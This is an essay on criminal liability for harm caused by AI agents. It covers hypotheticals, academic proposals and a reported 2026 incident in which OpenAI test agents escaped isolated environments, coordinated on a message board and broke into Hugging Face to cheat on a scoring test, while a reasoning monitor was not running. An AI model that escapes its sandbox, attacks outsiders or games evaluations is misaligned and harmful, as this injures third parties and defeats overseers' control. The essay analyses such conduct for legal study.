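In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. A manufacturer is normally responsible for defects in its products. But a learning machine can behave in ways that its manufacturer could not have predicted and its operator cannot control, so it seems unfair to blame either. As Krook summarises the argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. The problem is worse when several agents work together, because each one responds to its developer's instructions, its user's request and the other agents' messages.

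One reply is that people can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. The owner of an aggressive dog, for example, can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom. Mukherjee and Chang argue that developers cannot call a danger unforeseeable if their own system's logs contained warnings of it. But they accept that nobody is at fault for behaviour that no reasonable developer could have predicted and that weak safeguards did not enable, so their argument only narrows the responsibility gap.

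Strict liability would close the compensation gap, because whoever ran the agent would have to pay. Krook would also apply it in criminal law to risks that are common knowledge. But the culpability gap would remain, because it requires no proof of fault.

More radically, the European Parliament once suggested giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The European Commission did not adopt the idea. Critics feared that an electronic person would become a "legal black hole", taking over its makers' duties although nobody could meaningfully punish it. It might also be unable to pay damages, since it would own only what its makers had given it.

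Another option is to accept that some of these harms are accidents, like the crush of pedestrians in List's example. This is reasonable in principle, but a court still has to distinguish accidents from harms caused by a badly designed system.

### A pump order placed by three agents

Suppose a hospital needs another pump for its cold room, and three AI agents from different firms handle the order. The pump supplier's agent answers customers' questions and has access to defect reports. The hospital's agent keeps records of its rooms, including their temperatures. An AI developer provides a purchasing agent, which asks the hospital's agent what the hospital needs and the supplier's agent for a price. It then places the order and ticks a box confirming that the pump suits the room.

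The supplier's system received a report the night before that the pump misreads in the cold, but no employee has read it. The pump misreads and a patient dies. The table shows who acted, who had the relevant information and what each firm arguably should have checked. The hospital is the deployer, the firm using the purchasing agent.

| Firm | What its agent did | What its records showed | What it should arguably have checked |
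|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Quoted a price | The pump misreads in the cold | Whether new defect reports affected pending orders |
| Hospital (deployer) | Named the room | The room is cold | Whether equipment suits its rooms |
| Developer | Placed the order and confirmed that the pump suited the room | Neither fact | Whether its agent had evidence for what it confirmed |

The existing rules work even worse here than in the original example. The collective knowledge doctrine does not help, because no single company had both facts. Britain's corporate manslaughter law applies to each organisation's management separately. Canada's section 22.1 comes closer to working, because a company's representatives include its contractors, so a court could consider the developer's conduct together with that of the hospital's staff. The prosecution would still have to show that the responsible senior officers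 at the hospital fell well below the expected standard, and each firm can plausibly say it expected another to check.

### Treating an AI's conduct as the company's

Some philosophers think that a notebook or a calculator can be part of a person's mind if it contributes enough to their thinking. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis applies this theory to companies and proposes that a company's mind can include its algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) offers a test that courts could apply more easily. A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it.

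Treating software as an employee would be useful in a case like Uber's, because a court could ask whether the company would have been liable for a human employee who drove as the car did. It is less useful for the pump order, mainly because the rule applies only if an employee did wrong, and three honest clerks who did what the three agents did would not be guilty. A smaller problem is that the purchasing agent might have two employers, since the developer controls how it works and earns a fee, while the hospital gives it instructions and receives the pump. In that case, both firms can be liable.

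The rule would help more if the purchasing agent had received both facts and confirmed the order anyway. Even then, a court would have to decide what it means for software to know something. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, sets out criteria that any such rule should meet and concludes that most available rules fail them.

### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang do not look for a guilty mind in the AI. They would use three features of the system as evidence about the people and companies that built, sold and used it:

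- **Goals.** What the developers designed or trained the system to achieve is evidence of what they intended.
- **Predictions.** Warnings and risk scores in its logs are evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- **Safeguards.** Its filters, approval steps and testing are evidence of how much care they took.

A court would then draw a diagram with arrows from people and companies to the agents they influenced, and judge how much each influence contributed to the harm. In the article's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. If the developer valued fast data collection above legality and ignored warnings in the logs, its arrow is "heavy" and the user's is "light". A user who told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions would also have a heavy arrow.

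Mukherjee and Chang decide which safeguards a company should have used by applying a well-known negligence formula, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost £1 per order to make the purchasing agent look for evidence before confirming that a pump is suitable. If one order in 100,000 would otherwise cause a loss of £2 million, the expected loss is £20 per order, so the developer was careless to leave out the check. If the supplier had deliberately kept defect reports where its sales agent could not find them, it would be more culpable than if it had only been careless.

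This method gives a court much better questions to ask about negligence than "what did the AI intend?" It is less convincing about intention, because a developer that rewards an agent for completing orders quickly wants quick orders and probably has no wish to harm patients. Mukherjee and Chang cite the collective knowledge doctrine as a precedent for inferring a company's intent from scattered evidence, but American courts have mostly refused to use it that way. The weights are also matters of judgement, and the method does not set how heavy an arrow must be for a conviction. In the pump case, the court would need logs from three firms, and even good tools for tracing failures often identify the wrong agent as the cause.

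### Measuring what a firm knows through its AI

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to put a number on a company's knowledge. The idea is that a company knows a fact if its systems can establish it quickly and reliably. Each method of finding out has a score:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + time taken / reference time)

The error rate combines the chances that the system fails to find the right document, that the AI misstates its contents, and that the final check goes wrong. If these are 5, 2 and 3 per cent, the chance that everything works is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90. If the search takes 2 minutes and the reference time is 10 minutes, the score is about 0.75. A clerk who never made a mistake but needed ten hours to search the files would score less than 0.02.

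The company's score for a fact is that of its best available method, and it counts as knowing the fact if the score passes a threshold that depends on the stakes. Perrier uses the scores to separate several states of mind:

| State of mind | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Ran a fast and reliable search |
| Constructive knowledge | Could have run one but did not |
| Wilful blindness | Deliberately avoided a cheap search that would almost certainly have revealed the truth |
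| Recklessness | Relied on a system despite clear evidence that it was unreliable |

The formula is flawed because it measures how well a company can answer a question, but not what the answer is. In one of Perrier's examples, a device maker's monitoring system reports a failure rate of 0.1 per cent when the safe limit is 0.05 per cent. Perrier treats this result as lowering the score for the claim that the device is safe, but the formula gives the same score whatever failure rate the system finds. Speed is also an odd measure of actual knowledge, since a company that takes a month to discover a defect then knows about it as well as one that takes a second.

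The score is better suited to constructive knowledge, where it resembles Diamantis's functional test and shares its risk of treating carelessness as knowledge. So far Perrier has demonstrated the method only in a toy simulation with 62 invented documents.

In the pump case, the supplier scores high on the fact that the pump misreads in the cold, and the hospital scores high on the fact that the room is cold. Neither scores well on the conclusion that the pump is unsafe there, because Perrier's measure counts only a firm's own methods. A court could extend the measure to include questions that one firm's agent can put to another's. The purchasing agent might have needed only a second to learn from the supplier's agent that the pump was unsafe in the cold. That makes the failure to ask look careless, but it would go too far to say that a hospital knows everything its suppliers would tell it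 if asked.

The next table applies the three proposals to the pump order and to AI versions of the two variants. In variant (a), none of the firms built a way for safety warnings to reach a purchasing agent. In variant (b), the supplier's managers hid defect reports from its sales agent.

| Proposal | Basic case | (a) No channel for warnings | (b) Supplier hid the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantis: AI as employee | No firm guilty | No firm guilty | Supplier guilty only if a manager committed a crime |
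| Mukherjee and Chang: operational agency | Developer negligent if a check was cheap | Evidence of negligence against all three firms | Strong evidence of recklessness or worse against the supplier |
| Perrier: knowledge score | No firm knew the pump was unsafe in that room | Evidence of negligence, not knowledge | Supplier wilfully blind to the defect |

### Collectives of agents as companies

If a company can be a group agent, perhaps a team of AI agents can be one too. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents could form such groups, much as people form corporations, and that a group might have goals its members lack. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal to treat an advanced AI like a limited liability company. The AI would have to carry insurance, and its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. A legislature could apply this to a team of agents by having the team registered,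 which would give victims an entity to sue and a fund to pay them.

This might suit a permanent team that runs a business, but it fits the pump order badly. The three agents exchanged a few messages and had no shared decision procedure, which both French and List look for in a group agent. Tomašev and colleagues themselves distinguish groups of agents from agents that only trade with each other, and the pump order was a trade. Firms might also use registered teams to limit their own liability. The insurance would have to be large enough to cover the harm, and even then, compensating the patient's family would not show that anyone was to blame.

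### Pricing programs and RealPage

Antitrust law already faces cases in which competing firms' programs cause harm together. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. But American law allows tacit collusion, such as when two petrol stations watch each other's signs and both keep their prices high without any agreement. This can cost drivers as much as a secret deal would.

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) gives two reasons for allowing parallel pricing. Similar prices are poor evidence of wrongdoing, because each firm may be responding sensibly to the same market. A court would also struggle to find a remedy, because setting prices itself or restricting their publication would do more harm than good.

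Pricing programs can collude tacitly. In an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), programs consistently learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. They did not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. They kept prices high by punishing a rival that cut its price and then gradually returning to the higher level. If two real firms used such programs, customers would overpay even though nobody at either firm had agreed to raise prices.

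Sethi argues that algorithms also help courts get round both problems. This seems plausible, because a court can rerun a program with different prices to see how it reacts, which it cannot do with a shopkeeper. The court could then order the firm to change the program instead of setting prices itself. But a program may have learned its behaviour from a rival's program, so the court might need both programs. The test would show only what the program does, not that anyone wanted it to collude, so it supports a civil order better than a criminal charge.

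The best-known real case, which involves more human choice, concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on their leases and empty flats, and that RealPage used the data to push rents up. Landlords who rejected a recommendation had to explain why. In a separate case brought by tenants, a federal court in Tennessee held in 2023 that handing pricing decisions to a common decision maker could plausibly amount to an unlawful agreement.

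Most of the major claims have led to settlements. In November 2025 the Tennessee court gave preliminary approval to deals in which 27 landlords would pay $141.8 million and stop sharing such data with RealPage. The same month, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, but would include no fine or admission of wrongdoing.

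Settlements do not establish whether anyone broke the law. Even so, the case was easier than the one Calvano's experiment suggests, because people at each landlord had chosen to share data and use the same software, and a court could look for the agreement in those choices. If each landlord had bought a different program and the programs had learned to keep rents high, a court would have had no such choices to examine.

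### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

People in a group sometimes ignore a danger that each would have dealt with alone, because everyone assumes that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of AI agents.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents built on the same model.

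In a study of five Anthropic models, programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis patients than programs built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With the two weakest models, the difference was about 1 and 5 points. However, in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

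To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' logs. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, noticed less often that it was missing patients, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The model that read the logs had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

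Some obvious remedies were unreliable and often left a large gap: group chats, having the agents review each other's code, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, was more effective. This role is much like that of the overseers Thompson recommends for governments. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

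The study used only Anthropic's models, but it still matters for negligence. A firm that now sets up a team of agents with nobody in charge of overall safety will find it harder to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable, or that no practical precaution was available.

The remedy is harder to apply to the pump order, because no firm can appoint a safety lead with power over the other firms' systems. The hospital could come closest through its contracts, by requiring the supplier's agent to disclose known defects before every sale and the developer's agent to confirm only what it had checked. If the hospital imposed neither requirement, and a careful hospital would have, a court could hold it responsible for the missing check without deciding what any of the agents knew.

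## Harm from decisions spread across an AI developer

When agents from several firms cause harm together, each can say it expected another to check. A company that builds, trains and runs all the agents itself does not have that excuse, but its employees may each see only some of the warnings. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the break-in, although several people there had seen signs of trouble in the weeks before.

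### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It kept the agents in isolated computing environments, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, played a smaller part.

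OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained access to parts of its production systems, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Their main aim was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

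Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined in because they thought it would help the group, though some refused.

The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received over a thousand transcripts, so their account of the agents is fairly reliable. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI's staff had handled earlier warnings, a question on which the main source is OpenAI itself.

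### Who knew what

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, together with a blog post. The table draws on both.

| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent had used the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI has not explained |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the message board and moving through the internal network | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
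| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal system that the agents used | Took the system offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | A new alert led them to the tests, and then to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

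This resembles the pump example, except that the engineer and the salesperson each knew a fact that seemed harmless, while each group at OpenAI had seen something that was already worrying. The June responders considered stopping the test and decided they didn't need to.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It says the actions resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

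In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should have". The blog post's wording comes close to admitting carelessness, although a court would judge the responders by what they could reasonably have seen in June.

A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticises the technical report for including almost none of the employees' reasoning. This is the most serious gap for anyone assessing guilt, because the June decision could have been sensible, careless or reckless, depending on why the responders thought the test could safely continue.

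### Looking for one guilty employee

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the resulting damage, or no fault at all, but the access must still be intentional.

Nothing that OpenAI or the outside investigators have published suggests that an employee meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. If the June responders saw a danger and hoped it wouldn't materialize, they may have been reckless about what the software would do, but that is different from intentionally breaking into a computer. There is therefore no employee's crime to attribute to OpenAI under respondeat superior.

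The senior manager test fails for the same reason. It also requires someone more senior than an on-call responder, and it would apply only if the case had a sufficient connection with the United Kingdom. A head of security or research would probably count as a senior manager, but could not have intended a break-in they knew nothing about.

Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's algorithms as its employees would lead to a different answer. OpenAI quotes the remark "This is arguably unauthorized" from one agent's reasoning. A human tester who wrote that and then broke into another company's servers to cheat on a test would very probably be guilty. Human hackers rarely leave such direct evidence of what they were thinking.

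OpenAI could dispute both of the proposal's conditions. It trained the agents and could shut them down, but they had escaped its controls, so it is a little odd to say that the company substantially controlled them. OpenAI also gained nothing from the cheating, because it spoiled the company's own test. A court might answer that OpenAI benefited from running such tests overall, much as an employer benefits from a salesperson's work even if one sale goes wrong. Prosecutors cannot use this argument today because the proposal is not law.

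### Adding up the warnings

By the time the tests resumed on 7 July, different people at OpenAI knew that agents were communicating, had reached the internet without permission and had compromised an internal system. A court that combined what these people knew would have strong evidence that the company knew of a serious risk.

The prosecution would still have no evidence that the company knew about the break-in, which had not happened yet. The warnings indicated that an attack on an outside company was more likely, but nobody could have deduced from them that one would occur, whereas someone with both facts about the pump could have deduced that it was unsafe. Even the strong version of the collective knowledge doctrine attributes only conclusions to a company, not predictions. Because hacking requires intentional access, the prosecution would also need the wider theory of collective intent,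 which American courts have mostly rejected.

Events in May might strengthen the case. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site nearly two months before the main attack. OpenAI also describes agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts that month, but says it has no evidence linking this to the incident Hugging Face disclosed in July. If the team that noticed the forbidden internet access also knew what the agents were doing with it, then somebody at OpenAI knew that an outside company was already a target. It is equally possible that OpenAI discovered what the agents were doing only when it went back through its logs.

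Diamantis's functional test would measure how easily a system at OpenAI could have connected the warnings. This would probably have taken little effort, because the company needed only to compare a few reports from its own staff. Whether the connection was obvious depends on what other developers' systems would have caught, and their record is poor. Since July, Anthropic has disclosed that its models hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta has blamed a misconfiguration for a test in which a model got onto the internet and hacked another company, and Google has made a similar disclosure, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story.

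These disclosures would help OpenAI under the functional test, since the whole industry seems to have had similar blind spots. They will hurt any developer whose agents break out of a test in 2027, because no one can now plausibly call such a breakout unforeseeable.

### How OpenAI trained and tested its agents

The evidence about OpenAI as an organisation is much stronger than the evidence against any one employee. Some of the evidence about OpenAI concerns training. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which makes the models more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward. During one of the training runs that produced the main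 research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch.

Under Bucy's theory of corporate ethos, a court would look at how a company pays its staff, and training rewards are a fair equivalent. A bank that paid bonuses for accounts opened by fraud could not easily blame the staff alone. But the comparison helps the prosecution only if the company knew what it was rewarding. OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the cheats it had seen and discovered the new ones after the incident. This looks more like a badly designed bonus scheme than a wish for break-ins. Under Bant's theory, OpenAI's position would be much worse if researchers had reported the pattern before July and the company had kept the same rewards.

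The choice of test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get. Sales managers create a similar temptation when they set targets their staff can't reach.

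OpenAI also had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that a practical precaution existed, but the estimate probably overstates what the company could have caught in July, because OpenAI has since improved the software using lessons from the incident.

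The weakness most like the missing channel in variant (a) of the pump example is in how OpenAI passed on warnings. It had a process for security incidents, but it was not clear whether the security team, the safety team or the researchers were responsible for strange behaviour by an agent. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a test, which suggests that the old rules left this unclear. That would help to explain why the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not recognise the importance of the message board, which one team had seen in May.

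OpenAI can make a reasonable defence. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by finding weaknesses that nobody knew about. When responders discovered the compromised system on 5 July, they took it offline the same day, fixed what they had found and warned the company that made it. This conduct is far from the flagrant indifference described to the jury in the Bank of New England trial. The decision to resume testing two days later is harder to defend, but it may have been an ordinary misjudgement.

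A jury could still find OpenAI seriously careless but have no offence to convict it of. Britain's 2007 Act applies only when someone dies. Australia's section 12.4 covers only offences of negligence, and hacking is usually an offence of intention. If the agents had disrupted a hospital and a patient had died, the same decisions by the same staff could have supported a charge of corporate manslaughter. OpenAI's criminal liability therefore depends partly on what the agents happened to attack.

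### What OpenAI changed afterwards

A court applying Fisse and Braithwaite's theory of reactive fault would look at what OpenAI did after learning of the harm. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that it also paused one kind of training on its newer models for two weeks. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or tests.

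On 27 June, the test was wrongly allowed to continue because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The most relevant reform now requires responders to pause an activity after a very serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

This is a strong response on paper, although parts of it were still only plans in August, including a system to stop dangerous tests automatically. OpenAI has also described another incident, in which a misconfiguration gave its models access to the public internet during a test run by Irregular, an outside firm. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October the company was revealing more rogue activity by its agents. An incident from before the reforms is not evidence that they failed, but a similar failure on OpenAI's own systems afterwards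 would suggest that the company had not learned enough.

The table shows how each rule applies to the public facts and what evidence might change the result.

| Rule | Likely result | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Not guilty | An employee knew that agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue |
| Senior manager test | Not guilty, even if British law applied | A senior manager did so |
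| Collective knowledge | Knew of a serious risk, but not guilty of hacking | An employee intended the break-in, as courts have refused to combine intentions |
| Organisational fault | Probably careless, but no offence that fits | Staff had reported the faulty rewards or asked for monitoring, and managers refused to act |
| Reactive fault | Not at fault so far | OpenAI ignored its new rules, or refused to compensate Hugging Face |

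### Uber and Cruise

Prosecutors have already had to decide whether to charge companies that lost control of software during testing or early use. In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian.

There was considerable evidence that Uber was at fault. It had cut the safety operators in each car from two to one, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Its software could not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A few days before the crash, a manager had emailed senior colleagues about frequent collisions and poorly trained operators. In November 2019, eight months after prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, federal investigators published their findings. They blamed the driver but also traced several contributing failures to the company's "inadequate safety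 culture".

The driver's prosecution shows what may happen when the law can hold only individuals responsible. In the Hugging Face case, the nearest equivalent to the driver is whoever was on call on 27 June. Charging that person would be much harder to justify, because the driver's main job was to watch the road, while the responder had to judge unfamiliar behaviour under rules that OpenAI has since decided were inadequate.

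Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, faced a criminal charge over a report its staff wrote about a crash, rather than over the crash itself. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise sent the federal road safety regulator a report that left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

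Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on the day after the crash. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators. Cruise's later admission was more damaging than the review, which is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

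The Cruise case was legally simpler. Many individuals knew the whole story, so nobody had to combine facts known to different people, and a false report is a human act even when it describes what a machine did. OpenAI was much more candid, announcing its involvement in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. But it now has to answer several official inquiries, and a false answer to any of them could be easier to prosecute than the break-in.

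### Inquiries into the break-in

By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He did not want to punish someone who had built a model lawfully before a criminal altered it. In the Hugging Face case, nobody built the model to commit a crime and no outsider altered it. Patel's approach would exclude almost all harm that companies cause unintentionally.

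Todd Blanche, who is now Attorney General, has said that the Justice Department has no plans to regulate AI but will investigate anyone associated with it who breaks criminal law. This is compatible with prosecuting a developer, but his December 2025 policy requires a culpable individual, and on the public facts there isn't one.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that a developer is like a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone. This is a good argument for making a developer pay for the damage. It supports a conviction only if the law makes it a crime to leave an AI system unsecured, and American hacking law has no such offence.

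Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 10 September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He sent Sam Altman, the chief executive, 16 questions (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). Legal recklessness would require proof that the leaders saw the danger and chose to ignore it. OpenAI's statement that the message board and its importance were not apparent covers only the leaders who handled the July outage. The answers to Hawley's questions may therefore be most useful for showing what Altman and other executives had been told.

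At least three states have demanded information:

- **Alabama** issued a subpoena on 24 August. The attorney general, Steve Marshall, is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- **California** opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October.
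- **Delaware** had served one by 2 November, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so none of these states has accused OpenAI of a crime by issuing one. Consumer protection law allows Alabama to ask about the company's controls without first finding a guilty employee. That law may not suit this case well, though, because Hugging Face was the victim of an attack, not a customer OpenAI had misled. Alabama would have a stronger case if it found that OpenAI had told the public its testing was safer than its staff believed.

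### Florida's criminal inquiry

Florida is investigating OpenAI over a different kind of harm, an attack at Florida State University in April 2025 in which a gunman killed two people. The state alleges that ChatGPT was connected to the attack. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an existing inquiry into OpenAI to consider criminal charges, then filed a lawsuit on 1 June 2026.

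On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction in that lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The request is separate from any criminal charge. Uthmeier has also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which may mean he doubts whether existing law is enough.

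Treating OpenAI as an accessory to the shooting would be difficult, because an accessory must intend to help. Probably no employee knew about the conversations, let alone wanted an attack. Evidence that staff had seen them and done nothing would be very damaging, but it would usually suggest carelessness rather than intent to help.

Carelessness matters more here than in the Hugging Face case because Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which means something close to reckless disregard for human life. A prosecutor could therefore look for evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot was helping people plan violence and failed to act. The prosecutor would still have to attribute that negligence to the company and prove that the negligence caused the deaths, even though someone else chose to fire the gun.

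## Proposed offences and duties for AI companies

Prosecutors in Florida have to apply an old manslaughter law to a chatbot's conversations, and no American offence fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Some reformers would create a new crime for AI companies. Others would make developers pay for all the damage their systems cause, or require them to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents.

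### Slabe's offence

Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, proposed a new crime in August 2026. It adapts section 199, Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, but starts from the harm instead of another person's crime. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. **Harm.** The conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold in the statute. Nobody has to show that the system knew or intended anything.
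2. **Defendant.** The company developed and deployed the system. Using it internally counts as deployment.

The company avoids conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

Internal use matters because OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the hacking. Slabe does not specify the threshold. A threshold based on deaths or very large losses would exclude the incident that prompted the proposal, because the agents took data and code but injured nobody.

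The main alternative to a new offence is Diamantis's rule, which treats a company's AI as its employee so that respondeat superior applies. One of Slabe's three reasons for preferring a new offence is that respondeat superior ignores how good a company's safeguards were. It does, but Congress could add a precautions defence to Diamantis's rule, so this is mainly an argument for adding that defence.

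Slabe also points out that an AI system has no state of mind. Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be hard to prove. That objection seems right for a first disaster, when there is no earlier conduct to form a pattern. It is less convincing when an agent has written that its own plan is "arguably unauthorized", as one of OpenAI's agents did.

The best reason for creating an offence like Slabe's is that prosecutors would not have to match an AI system's behaviour to a crime designed for people. Nobody is guilty under Diamantis's rule over the pump order placed by three AI agents, but Slabe's offence could apply because the patient died.

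However, Slabe's offence covers only a company that both developed and deployed the system. The hospital did not build its purchasing agent, and the supplier may have bought its sales agent from someone else. If so, the supplier could escape liability even if its managers hid defect reports from the agent and it was the most blameworthy firm. Changing "and" to "or" would solve this, but every small business that uses AI might have to prove that it took precautions against faults in software it cannot inspect.

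Slabe expects few convictions and mainly wants to change industry practice. Research on deterrence gives some reason to doubt that few convictions would do this, because the chance of punishment seems to matter. But even one conviction could allow a court to order a company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision.

### The Florida proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI takes part in crimes. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, any company that owns, controls or distributes the system would be liable. The proposal mainly targets companies with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Courts could fine a company, make it pay victims, appoint a monitor or suspend its activity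 in the state.

Uthmeier's office did not release the full text that day (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). The legislature cannot consider a bill until March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

The announced terms don't explain how software can take part in a crime. Courts do not recognise a program as having the guilty mind that murder requires, although Uthmeier has said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The law could instead apply whenever a criminal used the program, but then a company might be guilty because a burglar asked its chatbot for directions.

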